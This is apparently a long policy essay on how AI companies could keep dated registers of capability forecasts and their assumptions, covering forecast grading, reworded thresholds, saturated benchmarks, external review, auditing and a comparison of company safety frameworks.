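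In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the actual result was 40.7 per cent. But OpenAI announced o3's surprisingly high score while the survey was still open. People who answered before the announcement were around 30 per cent too low, and those who answered after it were around 10 per cent too high, so the accurate median came from combining two groups that were both wrong. The organisers could see this because they knew when each person had answered, which is a good reason to date every forecast and every revision.

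When a forecast is wrong, the company also needs to find out why. Suppose the invented company switches to the four-month doubling time in January 2027 and starts work on its safeguards at once. It expects a model to cross the threshold in 13.3 months and the safeguards to be ready nearly two months after that. But a model crosses the threshold after 9.3 months, in October 2027, so the safeguards will be almost six months late.

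At least two explanations fit the date. The testers may have missed half of what the January model could do, so that its true horizon was 32 hours. Or the horizon may have been 16 hours, as measured, and then doubled every 2.8 months.

| | Horizon was really 32 hours | Doubling time was really 2.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed to reach 160 hours | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| Months to the crossing | 2.32 × 4 = 9.3 | 3.32 × 2.8 = 9.3 |
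| True horizon on 1 April 2027 | 54 hours | 34 hours |
| True horizon on 1 July 2027 | 91 hours | 71 hours |
| Months for the next tenfold rise | 13.3 | 9.3 |

Suppose a further threshold lies at 1,600 hours and its safeguards take a year to build. If the starting level was wrong, the company can begin in October and finish a month early. If the doubling time was wrong, it will finish almost three months late even if it begins the same day. The staff can't tell from the crossing date which of these to expect. Both assumptions could also have been wrong, since a start of 23 hours and a doubling time of 3.3 months would fit the same date.

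The most direct check is to test the January model again with current tools. If it now scores 32 hours, the original test was at fault. To make this check possible, the company has to keep old models in working order and keep a record of how it tested them. The April and July results would also help if the testers had fixed their methods by then. Otherwise, they would contain the same error as January's.

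The 2025 survey's median revenue forecast was too low because both the starting level and the assumed growth were too low. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given the starting level as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure that was months out of date, and Epoch AI later put the true level at $6.4 billion. The median forecaster had in effect assumed that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level (16 ÷ 4.7), but it grew to about 4.8 times (30.4 ÷ 6.4). The starting level was too low by a factor of 1.36 and the growth multiple by a factor of 1.40. Multiplied together, these give the whole error of 1.9, so each explains about half of it. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, because many people who explained their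 forecasts mentioned only two- or threefold growth.

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, made much the same forecast, about $17 billion. The question asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve, but the companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to $17 billion, so Cotra at first blamed the error on misreading the question. Cotra then realised the forecast must have come from multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading had made no difference. A one-line note of the calculation would have prevented the confusion.

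### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters that includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, has graded its own predictions in unusual detail. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems take over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

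That number depends on several choices. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which the group considered less informative than what AI can do, so it averaged within categories first. A simple average would have been 75 per cent. The group's method gave it a lower score, but a company with more to lose should fix its weights before the results come in.

The group also had to decide which forecast to grade, because its original graph of time horizons contained an error. Actual progress ran at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that graph, and at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a trajectory from the group's model without the error. The score should be based on the published graph, because readers relied on it, but the corrected trajectory is a better test of the model's assumptions.

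In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the group's estimate of progress to 70–90 per cent of the scenario's pace, but it dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these was a score of 85 per cent on a software test, where the best model scored only 74.5 per cent. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed, but it means the new estimate isn't comparable with the earlier one, and a record of accuracy should keep the failed predictions.

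Part of the gap between scenario and reality arose because the group had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. After lowering that estimate, it put the speedup at the end of the year close to what it had originally assumed for the beginning.

Grading of this kind provides little evidence about the assumption that drew the most criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the computer model behind the scenario's dates and objected to a version of the forecast in which time horizons start at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The infinite series of doubling times (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on) adds up to 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then, even if it starts from a nanosecond.

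In this version, the curve depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. At 5 per cent, it would take 90 months to reach infinity. Yet the original model used exactly 10 per cent in every simulation, a choice titotal considered poorly justified. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and a later version of the model allowed for uncertainty in this figure, but the two still disagreed about the method. The curve was one of several that the forecasters used, and they switched to a different method once the horizon was long enough.

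The assumption is hard to check because it makes almost no difference at first:

| Months after the start | Doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10 per cent faster |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | About 10,000 hours |

A reviewer who checked after nine months would find that both curves fitted the data, and might record the 10 per cent assumption as "held" when the accurate entry would be "cannot tell". It helps to work out in advance when the predictions from two rival assumptions will differ by more than the measurement error, and to set the review date for then.

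By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would speed up, and the forecast depended heavily on the answer. It gave the most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Reworded thresholds

A company can change a threshold while a forecast about it is still open. Anthropic did this twice in the spring of 2026. Its February policy had described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean that either AI progress or researchers' productivity would double. In April the company specified that it meant progress, explaining in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double what comes out.

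Suppose that in March 2026 someone gave Anthropic a 40 per cent chance of crossing this threshold by December. Suppose also that by December AI had doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers but sped up overall progress by only a third. If the threshold refers to productivity, it has been crossed and the forecast scores 0.36, but if it refers to overall progress, it hasn't been crossed and the forecast scores 0.16. Anthropic saw the change in wording as a clarification that left the policy's substance much the same, and its staff probably saw it that way too. A forecaster who had understood the February wording differently would see it as a new question.

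The company's April threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team of experts to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May the company revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision changed the substance of the threshold, so forecasts from April and June concern different events.

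A register entry should include the full wording of the threshold, so that if the company later rewords it, reviewers can still score the forecast against the original. If the original wording has two reasonable readings, the reviewer should publish a score for each. The new wording should get its own entry and forecast. Staff may therefore have to keep running a test they no longer think is useful, but usually only until the old forecast expires.

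When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion and began to track biological and chemical risks differently. AI Digest expected at the time to leave both questions unresolved. The final grading left out persuasion but counted the chemical and biological question as a "yes", because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard. That decision raised the average Brier score for the median forecasts from 0.14 to 0.26. Neither leaving the question out nor grading it by the old standard is unreasonable, but someone should have chosen between them before the answer was known.

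A company could also escape an embarrassing result by dropping a category shortly before a forecast about it fails. Publishing the number of unresolved forecasts, with a reason for each, would make this easier to spot.

### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which it had reserved for models that could substantially help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out this capability, as it had for earlier models. It had not determined that the model had the capability, and it continued to investigate.

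Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards without finding that its model had reached the capability threshold. A cautious company should do this, but it leaves forecasts about the threshold unresolved. Anyone who had forecast that an Anthropic model would reach it by June 2025 could point to the new safeguards, and anyone who had forecast the opposite could point to the lack of a finding. Graders can also give the safeguards too much weight. When the AI Futures Project judged that its prediction about AI and biological weapons seemed "on track", one of its two pieces of evidence was Anthropic's move to ASL-3. The move is some evidence of dangerous ability, but weaker evidence than a finding would have been.

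A register should contain two forecasts, one for when the company will no longer be able to rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and one for when a model will actually cross it. The first is easier to resolve and more useful for planning, because a company that acts on precaution needs its safeguards by that date. That date also comes earlier, possibly by a year or more, so a plan based on the second forecast would start too late.

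The forecast of the crossing can be marked "cannot tell" and recorded with both possible Brier scores. If staff had given the crossing a 20 per cent chance, the score would be 0.64 if it happened and 0.04 if it didn't. Later evidence may settle which score applies. Active Site's trial is the right kind of evidence for models from the summer of 2025, though a comparison of four successes with five won't settle much. The entry needs a review date, because without one it is likely to stay open indefinitely.

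### Tests that models outgrow

A forecast can also become unresolvable because the test is too easy. METR's time-horizon suite is the main source for forecasts like the invented company's. METR released a larger version in January 2026, but according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even this was nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of the tasks. A saturated test can show that a model's horizon is at least a certain length, but not whether it exceeds a much higher threshold.

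Near saturation, the results also depend more on how researchers analyse them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of older models less. A 20 per cent correction would reduce a measured horizon of 180 hours to 144, so a model that had crossed a 160-hour threshold would fall back below it. If horizons double every four months, that reduction equals about 1.3 months of progress.

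New versions of a test also make forecasts harder to check. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger task suite, but METR did not retest models from before 2023 on it. To estimate the long-run trend, the paper combined the old estimates for those models with new estimates for later ones, and again found a doubling time of seven months. But the recent trend was faster on the new suite than on the old one. This was one reason Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland. Some of that revision therefore reflects the change in the test and would have happened without any new models.

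The company can avoid most of this by keeping a fixed copy of the tasks and analysis code from the day of the forecast, and using it to decide the outcome. When it adopts a new version, it should run several models on both, so that a reviewer can separate the effect of the new test from the models' progress. Without a fixed copy, the tasks can change before the forecast is decided, as happened with another benchmark, OSWorld, which tests computer use. Its organisers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, halfway through the survey's forecast period.

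Before making the forecast, staff should also check that the test could detect a model crossing the threshold. For a 160-hour threshold, they need a fair number of tasks at least that long. Paying a skilled person to do each of a hundred such tasks once, to confirm its length, would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's working time. A company that won't pay for this should name in advance the other evidence it will accept, such as a model's success on a few real month-long projects.

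### Forecasts that change behaviour

If staff forecast that a capability threshold will be crossed early, and the company responds by cutting the computing power for its next model, the crossing may come later than they predicted. Their forecast would then score poorly even though it led to a useful response. A forecast can also bring a crossing forward, if a company hurries because a rival is predicted to be close to some capability.

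Forecasters usually deal with the possibility of deliberate slowdowns by making the forecast conditional. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for such slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. It decided that all its dates would from then on assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

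This is clearer, but it leaves room for excuses, since no company works as fast as it could. A condition therefore needs a resolution rule, just as a forecast does. The invented company might write: "This forecast applies if training compute stays within 20 per cent of the January plan and no pause lasts longer than a month." If the company breaks the condition, the reviewer doesn't score the forecast and records why. Staff can often still check the individual assumptions, such as whether a given increase in computing power improved the models as much as they expected.

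The Office for Budget Responsibility, the British government's independent official forecaster, has a similar problem, because ministers change taxes and spending after they read its forecasts. By law, it must base its forecasts on the government's current policies and assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. In its forecast evaluation reports, it separates the effect of later policy changes from errors about the economy and errors in its own models.

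An AI company could divide its forecast errors in the same way. If a model crossed a capability threshold five months later than forecast, a reviewer might attribute three months to managers postponing a training run and two to a longer doubling time than assumed. Only those two months would count against the forecasters' assumptions. A fixed annual review date also matters, because a company that can choose when to review its forecasts is likely to do so after a good year.

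## Who keeps the register and who may see it

A fixed review date stops a company from waiting for a favorable year to review its assumptions, but someone still has to decide what the evidence shows. In the invented company's register, the head of capability testing owns the entry on doubling times. The head is a good choice because they see every test result first and know its weaknesses. But they would be a bad owner of an entry that assumes the tests bring out everything a model can do, because marking it false would mean admitting that their own team had missed something.

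### Owning, challenging and closing an entry

An entry's owner should be someone who will see the signpost early and lose nothing by reporting it. The forecaster usually understands the assumption best but may be attached to it. The head of safeguards would take the blame if safeguards came late, so they have good reason to want an early warning. For the entry on testing, that motive probably matters more than technical knowledge, which outside testers can supply.

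Anyone who can read an entry should be able to challenge it, and the register should keep the objection next to the owner's reply. Anthropic has part of such a system. Under version 3.4 of its policy, at least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, and other staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted one. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but a bad forecast isn't a breach, so an employee who doubts a forecast's doubling time has to raise it as feedback on the report. The chief executive and the board receive that feedback, but the policy doesn't require anyone to answer it.

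A conflict of interest does most damage when an entry is closed, because a forecaster who also judges the outcome can settle doubtful cases in their own favour. Against that, the arrangement costs nothing, and the forecaster knows what the words were supposed to mean. Suppose staff give each of many crossings a 20 per cent chance, and a fifth of the outcomes are unclear, as in the study of Canadian analysts. Each unclear case scores 0.04 if the judge decides that no crossing happened and 0.64 otherwise, where lower is better. A forecaster who always decides that no crossing happened can improve the average score by as much as 0.12 without telling an outright lie.

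A test agreed in advance leaves less room for this. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of finished safety goals in their original wording, includes the goal of beating outsiders at finding weaknesses in its weapons filters. Anthropic set the goal, compared its automated system with the bug bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and declared the goal complete. It judged its own work, but it had already described in February which comparison would count.

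Capability thresholds leave more to interpretation. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer decides how to interpret the policy and also approves decisions to develop or release models. Giving one person both jobs makes responsibility clear and speeds up decisions. But a company would do better to let someone with no stake in the release, such as a board appointee, close a forecast. The forecaster can first write an account of what happened. If the two disagree, both views should stay in the register.

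### Internal, confidential and public registers

| Who can read it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and board | Entries can include real training plans and frank doubts | Outsiders have only the company's word |
| A regulator or auditor as well | Someone outside can check the evidence | The public has to trust that reader's judgement |
| Everyone | Many critics, and a record that is hard to alter quietly | Staff may write only what is easy to defend |

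Public criticism can be very useful. The critic titotal could object to the fixed 10 per cent in the *AI 2027* model only because the forecasters had published it. Anthropic's risk reports are public too, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

The August 2026 report shows how much information can be lost between access levels. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. It also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. But a reader who saw only that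 sentence could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

Zinner points out that METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the things Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating. Anthropic therefore seems to have the kind of forecasts a register would hold, but the public can't compare them with what happens.

A company can set different levels of access for different parts of the register. It could publish an entry's wording, probability and outcome, show the evidence to an auditor, and keep the training schedule private.

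### Four reasons for secrecy

The first reason is trade secrets. An entry on computing power may reveal when the next training run starts and how big it will be. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a real safety concern for anyone who fears a race, though withholding the details also benefits Anthropic commercially.

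One remedy is to publish the assumption without the date or the amount. An auditor who has the plan can test a statement such as "Training compute will stay within 20 per cent of our plan", but competitors learn very little from it.

Another option is to seal the entry and release it later. The company runs the text through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters, and publishes the string the same day. When the company releases the entry, anyone can hash the text again and check that the strings match. The company should add some random characters to the entry before hashing it, or outsiders could try likely wordings until one matched. It should also number its sealed entries and commit to a release date for each. Otherwise it could seal ten different forecasts and release only the one that came true. Sealing lets outsiders check a forecast afterwards but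 doesn't warn them in advance, so it suits entries on training plans better than forecasts that governments need in order to prepare.

The second concern is that attackers could learn from an entry that the filters won't be ready until March, and so know how long they have. The company can publish the capability forecast and withhold the gap in its defences until it has closed it. Disclosure after the event still has value, and a register needs corrections like the one Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to Constantin, Anthropic revealed in its August risk report that the filters had been off for those chats, over 11 months, and downgraded its own February verdict.

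Legal exposure is harder to deal with. The invented company's planners gave a 20 per cent chance to the assumption behind their schedule. If the company kept to that schedule and a disaster followed, the victims' lawyers would quote the figure in court. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise staff not to write it down, and managers would lose the number that should have changed their minds. Legislators could protect companies that record an honest probability while still holding them liable for ignoring it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, similarly recommends "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing.

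The last reason applies to companies that sell shares. A forecast that a model will cross a threshold in spring could move the share price, and staff who had read it could trade on it. The company can publish forecasts at fixed times, to everyone at once, and bar those staff from trading until then. US law shields some forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and names the important factors that could make them wrong. Naming those factors is quite close to listing assumptions. The shield doesn't cover initial share offerings.

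Securities rules can also lead companies to disclose information. Anthropic declared in a prospectus amendment that its automated research threshold had been met, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only the safety documents would have missed it. The same wording should appear in the securities filing and the safety documents on the same day.

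### Anthropic's external review rules

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic describes external review of its risk reports as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. Reviewers must have significant expertise in testing for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the choice of reviewer.

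These rules don't cover friendships or shared workplaces. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The social ties are a fair worry, but they haven't stopped METR from disagreeing in public, since METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The point about revocable authority is harder to answer, because one critical review doesn't show whether Anthropic would revoke that authority after several.

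Reviewers see nearly everything in the report. Anthropic may redact their copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, though it may divide the sections among several reviewers. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve the report before the review, so the review cannot affect their approval. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

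Even a prompt review is out of date by the time it is published. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, as part of a longer investigation, but the review covered the models as of 15 July. A time horizon that doubles every four months would almost have doubled between those dates.

Review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's automated research threshold. The Trust can request a review at other times, but that review may stay private.

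Read strictly, the first condition did not make a review compulsory after Anthropic's November declaration, because the declaration was based on future models and no existing model was "highly capable". Anthropic would struggle to justify refusing a review, since it lists external review among its plans for that threshold, but the rule should explicitly require one.

### Whether reviewers have to look at forecasts

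Anthropic asks reviewers whether a report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, which key claims they disagree with and what would reduce the risk. Reviewers also judge the redactions. The scope of the review doesn't exclude forecasts, and reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential.

Reviewers mostly assess what the company has written, and a risk report only has to cover models that already exist. Anthropic has to discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, but not when it expects to cross one. When it looks back, it has to cover changed safeguards, decisions to use models internally and missed safety goals, but it doesn't have to cover failed forecasts.

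When Anthropic uses a forecast that danger is near to declare a threshold met, as it did in November, reviewers would see that forecast. They might never see a forecast that danger is two years off, although that is the one that could lead a company to start its safeguards too late. Anthropic could fix this by adding the forecasts its safeguard plans rely on, and the results of earlier forecasts, to the required contents.

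Outsiders can do some of this work from public documents. On 6 November, four days before the declaration, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, based on METR's public report and the policy. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Checking such a conclusion properly requires the redacted evidence.

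### Auditing with deep access

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's own statements, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

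An auditor checking a register would benefit most from access to the company's staff and its records of computing allocation and decisions. The auditor could check an assumption about the next training run against the chips reserved for it, and use minutes to see whether anyone met after a signpost appeared. The auditor could also ask five researchers separately for their probabilities and compare the answers with the register. If the register lists 10 per cent and the researchers say 40, the company has a problem that no published document would reveal.

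The proposal also has an expiry rule that works much like a register. Audit findings would list their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one failed. Suppose an auditor approves the invented company's schedule in January, assuming that horizons double no faster than every seven months. In April the best model reaches 27 hours, above the agreed signpost of 24. The approval lapses that day, and the company can no longer cite it while deciding how to respond.

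Auditors would still struggle with assumptions that nobody knows how to test, such as the size of the compute gap. They might also go easy on a client that pays them. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of US listed companies.

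Most of this remains voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. A legal right of access would answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can withdraw the access it has granted.

### Signs of an empty register

A register can have every field filled in and still be useless, for instance when staff update entries only because an update is due. Anthropic's rushed three-month tests are an example of this kind of box-ticking. The employee who led the policy's 2026 rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. More rules about registers could easily do the same, which is another reason to keep the list short.

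The other way is strategic vagueness, where staff word entries so that nothing can refute them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the rewritten policy. Anthropic says in its defence that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid, which may be true. Readers can't tell from vague wording alone whether a company is being honest or evasive, but later versions of the document can help. If the uncertainty is honest, the wording should become more precise as evidence arrives, or at least come with a probability.

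| Sign in the document | Likely problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No entry has ever closed | Nobody goes back to them | The register is new |
| No entry has been marked false | Staff list only safe assumptions, or word them loosely | Few entries have closed |
| Every review is on time and no text ever changes | Box-ticking | Little has happened |
| Numbers turn into adjectives in later versions | Vagueness | A measure stopped working, and staff explain why |
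| "Cannot tell" is the usual outcome | Poor wording, or reluctance to judge | The tests have become too easy for the models |

A clean record is more suspicious the longer it gets. If staff gave each assumption an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the assumptions are independent, the chance that ten in a row hold is 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰), and the chance for twenty is about 1 per cent. Assumptions in this field tend to fail together, so the true chance of a clean run is higher, and staff may have been underconfident, as the Canadian analysts were. But after twenty closed entries and no failures, a reviewer should reread the wording of the entries.

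The best evidence that people use a register is a decision that changed because of it. If the invented company's records show that, after a test result, a specific entry prompted managers to move the start of safeguards work from September to April, the register has served its purpose, even if the rest of it is untidy.

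## What company safety frameworks record

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon do not call for an assumption register, and none appears to require the company to compare its old forecasts with what happened. Anthropic comes closest, because it has published a dated forecast and keeps a frank public log of its safety goals, but the log doesn't cover the forecast.

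The frameworks vary in age. Anthropic revised its policy on 8 July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework dates from 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more than a year older. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a replacement was coming, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. METR quoted the other four frameworks at length in December 2025, and the companies may have changed them since. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all seven companies' frameworks and five others for the organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

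A framework may require a company to publish a forecast, require only an internal one, or not require one. For OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, "not required" below means that no such requirement appears in METR's quotations or in Stelling and colleagues' scores.

| Framework | Forecast | Assumptions | Signpost and review date | Outcome compared | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
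| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Required, for an internal report | Not required | Review at the next round of tests, no signpost | Implied by a promise to improve the forecasts | "informal forecasts about the likelihood" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not required, but published in its roadmap without a probability | Not required | Risk report every three to six months, no signpost | Not required | "plausible, as soon as early 2027" |
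| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | "tracking and preparing for frontier capabilities" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Not required | Not required, but five published in a research paper | Alert thresholds, with no interval in months | Not required | Alerts come "marginally earlier" than the critical level |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | "assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" |
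| xAI, as of December 2025 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | "procedures that xAI may utilize" |
| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | Not required | Not required | Regular retests, no signpost | Not required | "important flexibility across different models and contexts" |
| Amazon, as of December 2025 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | "When evaluations demonstrate that an Amazon frontier model has crossed" |

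Meta and Amazon describe what they will do once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, so their rules don't cover forecasts.

xAI's framework has a further problem. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. xAI's Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. Anyone who had forecast when an xAI model would cross them would have been left with an answer to a question the company no longer asked.

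### Anthropic's policy and risk reports

Anthropic's 2025 policy, version 2.2, required more forecasting than its current one. It set four conditions for showing that a model was safely below a threshold, and one was to make the informal forecasts of future test results described earlier. If staff could not meet all four, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A model therefore could not formally pass without a forecast, though the forecast could be poor.

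Version 3.4 has no such condition. Its changelog still records that Anthropic introduced these estimates in October 2024, but has no entry for their removal. Anthropic almost certainly removed them in the complete rewrite of February 2026.

The rewritten policy requires risk reports instead. In each one, Anthropic must identify how its models could cause a catastrophe, give test results and other evidence for each model, describe the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and how the company plans to keep monitoring it.

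The rules on what each report must look back at would need only small additions to cover forecasts:

| What Anthropic must revisit | What it must explain | Possible addition for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that changed or lapsed since the last report | The effect on the overall level of risk | Assumptions that failed, and the effect on expected dates |
| Decisions to use new models inside the company between reports | How it made them, and whether they still look reasonable given new information | Whether the forecasts behind those decisions still look reasonable |
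| The Frontier Safety Roadmap | Changes to the goals, and any that it missed | Changes to forecasts, and any that proved wrong |

The rule on internal use is the most demanding of the three because it requires Anthropic to judge an old decision against later evidence, which is also the main work of checking a forecast. Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards in line with what a report describes, or to report noteworthy departures, but it has made no similar promise about its expectations.

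About once a year, Anthropic will also commission an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not of the results. The reviewers could notice if a report left out a missed goal, but would have no reason to object if it left out a missed forecast.

The focus on existing models has one exception. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, and argues that it should carry on partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its "current and future model capabilities" with those of its competitors. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report in which this argument plays a major role. Forecasts are therefore compulsory when the company is defending a decision to proceed, but they would be more useful earlier, when it could still start work on safeguards.

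Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay also depend on forecasts. One applies if the company has developed, or "will imminently develop", a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" do the same. The policy doesn't define "soon". If Anthropic expects a rival to catch up in nine months, the commitment applies if "soon" means six months, but not if it means twelve. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a commitment applies and will have to use its judgement. That is fair, since competitors hide their plans, but it is also a strong reason to write down the forecast and define "soon" before the decision arises.

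### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic keeps much better records of its goals. The public version of its roadmap, which leaves out some sensitive details, has a change log with twelve entries dated between 2 April and 19 October 2026. Most entries give a reason for the change, and an archive preserves the old goals.

One goal was to explore unusually strong security through two "moonshot" projects: a research environment cut off from outside networks, and a way to verify that an output came from the intended model. On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September, saying it wanted to concentrate on a broader set of security improvements. It added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". Outsiders can see from this entry which date changed,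 why, and which expectation had weakened.

In the October entry, Anthropic said it had broadly achieved the substance of both projects, but acknowledged that it had not focused on matching physical security for the isolated environment. The log doesn't give the date the work finished, so a reader can't tell whether the company met the new deadline.

Anthropic has also dropped goals. In May it decided not to set a new goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would put enough pressure on staff. In October it retired its goal for keeping its Claude models in line with their published principles. It conceded that it had tested its arguments for the models' good behaviour less than it had intended, and said that one new check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

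The company has promised to try not to weaken goals merely because it can't achieve them. The log helps outsiders judge whether the company is keeping this promise, though not conclusively. For example, the moonshot delay of four and a half months came from a change of priorities announced ten days before the deadline, which is hard for outsiders to distinguish from falling behind.

The roadmap's separate section on expectations also contains a forecast. Anthropic believes its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields, including AI, "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by then. This links a capability forecast to a plan for safeguards, which is the purpose of a register, and is more than most companies publish.

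The broad security improvements that Anthropic put ahead of its moonshots are not due until 1 July 2027. If "early 2027" means January to March, the company could have such systems three to six months before it finishes that work. Anthropic promised only "most" of the goals by then, so this gap doesn't break its promise, but a reader has to compare two parts of the page to notice it.

The forecast has a threshold and an earliest date but no probability, so it can hardly turn out wrong. Anthropic names no assumptions, signposts or review date for it. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, but it based this on future models, so the declaration doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

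Anthropic also seems not to have updated the expectations section in the October revision. The section still refers to "provable inference", a name Anthropic had stopped using, according to its own log, and to measures from the goal the company had just retired. Its description of the threshold for novel weapons follows wording the company replaced in May. None of these slips is serious, but they suggest that staff revisit the goals more carefully than the forecasts.

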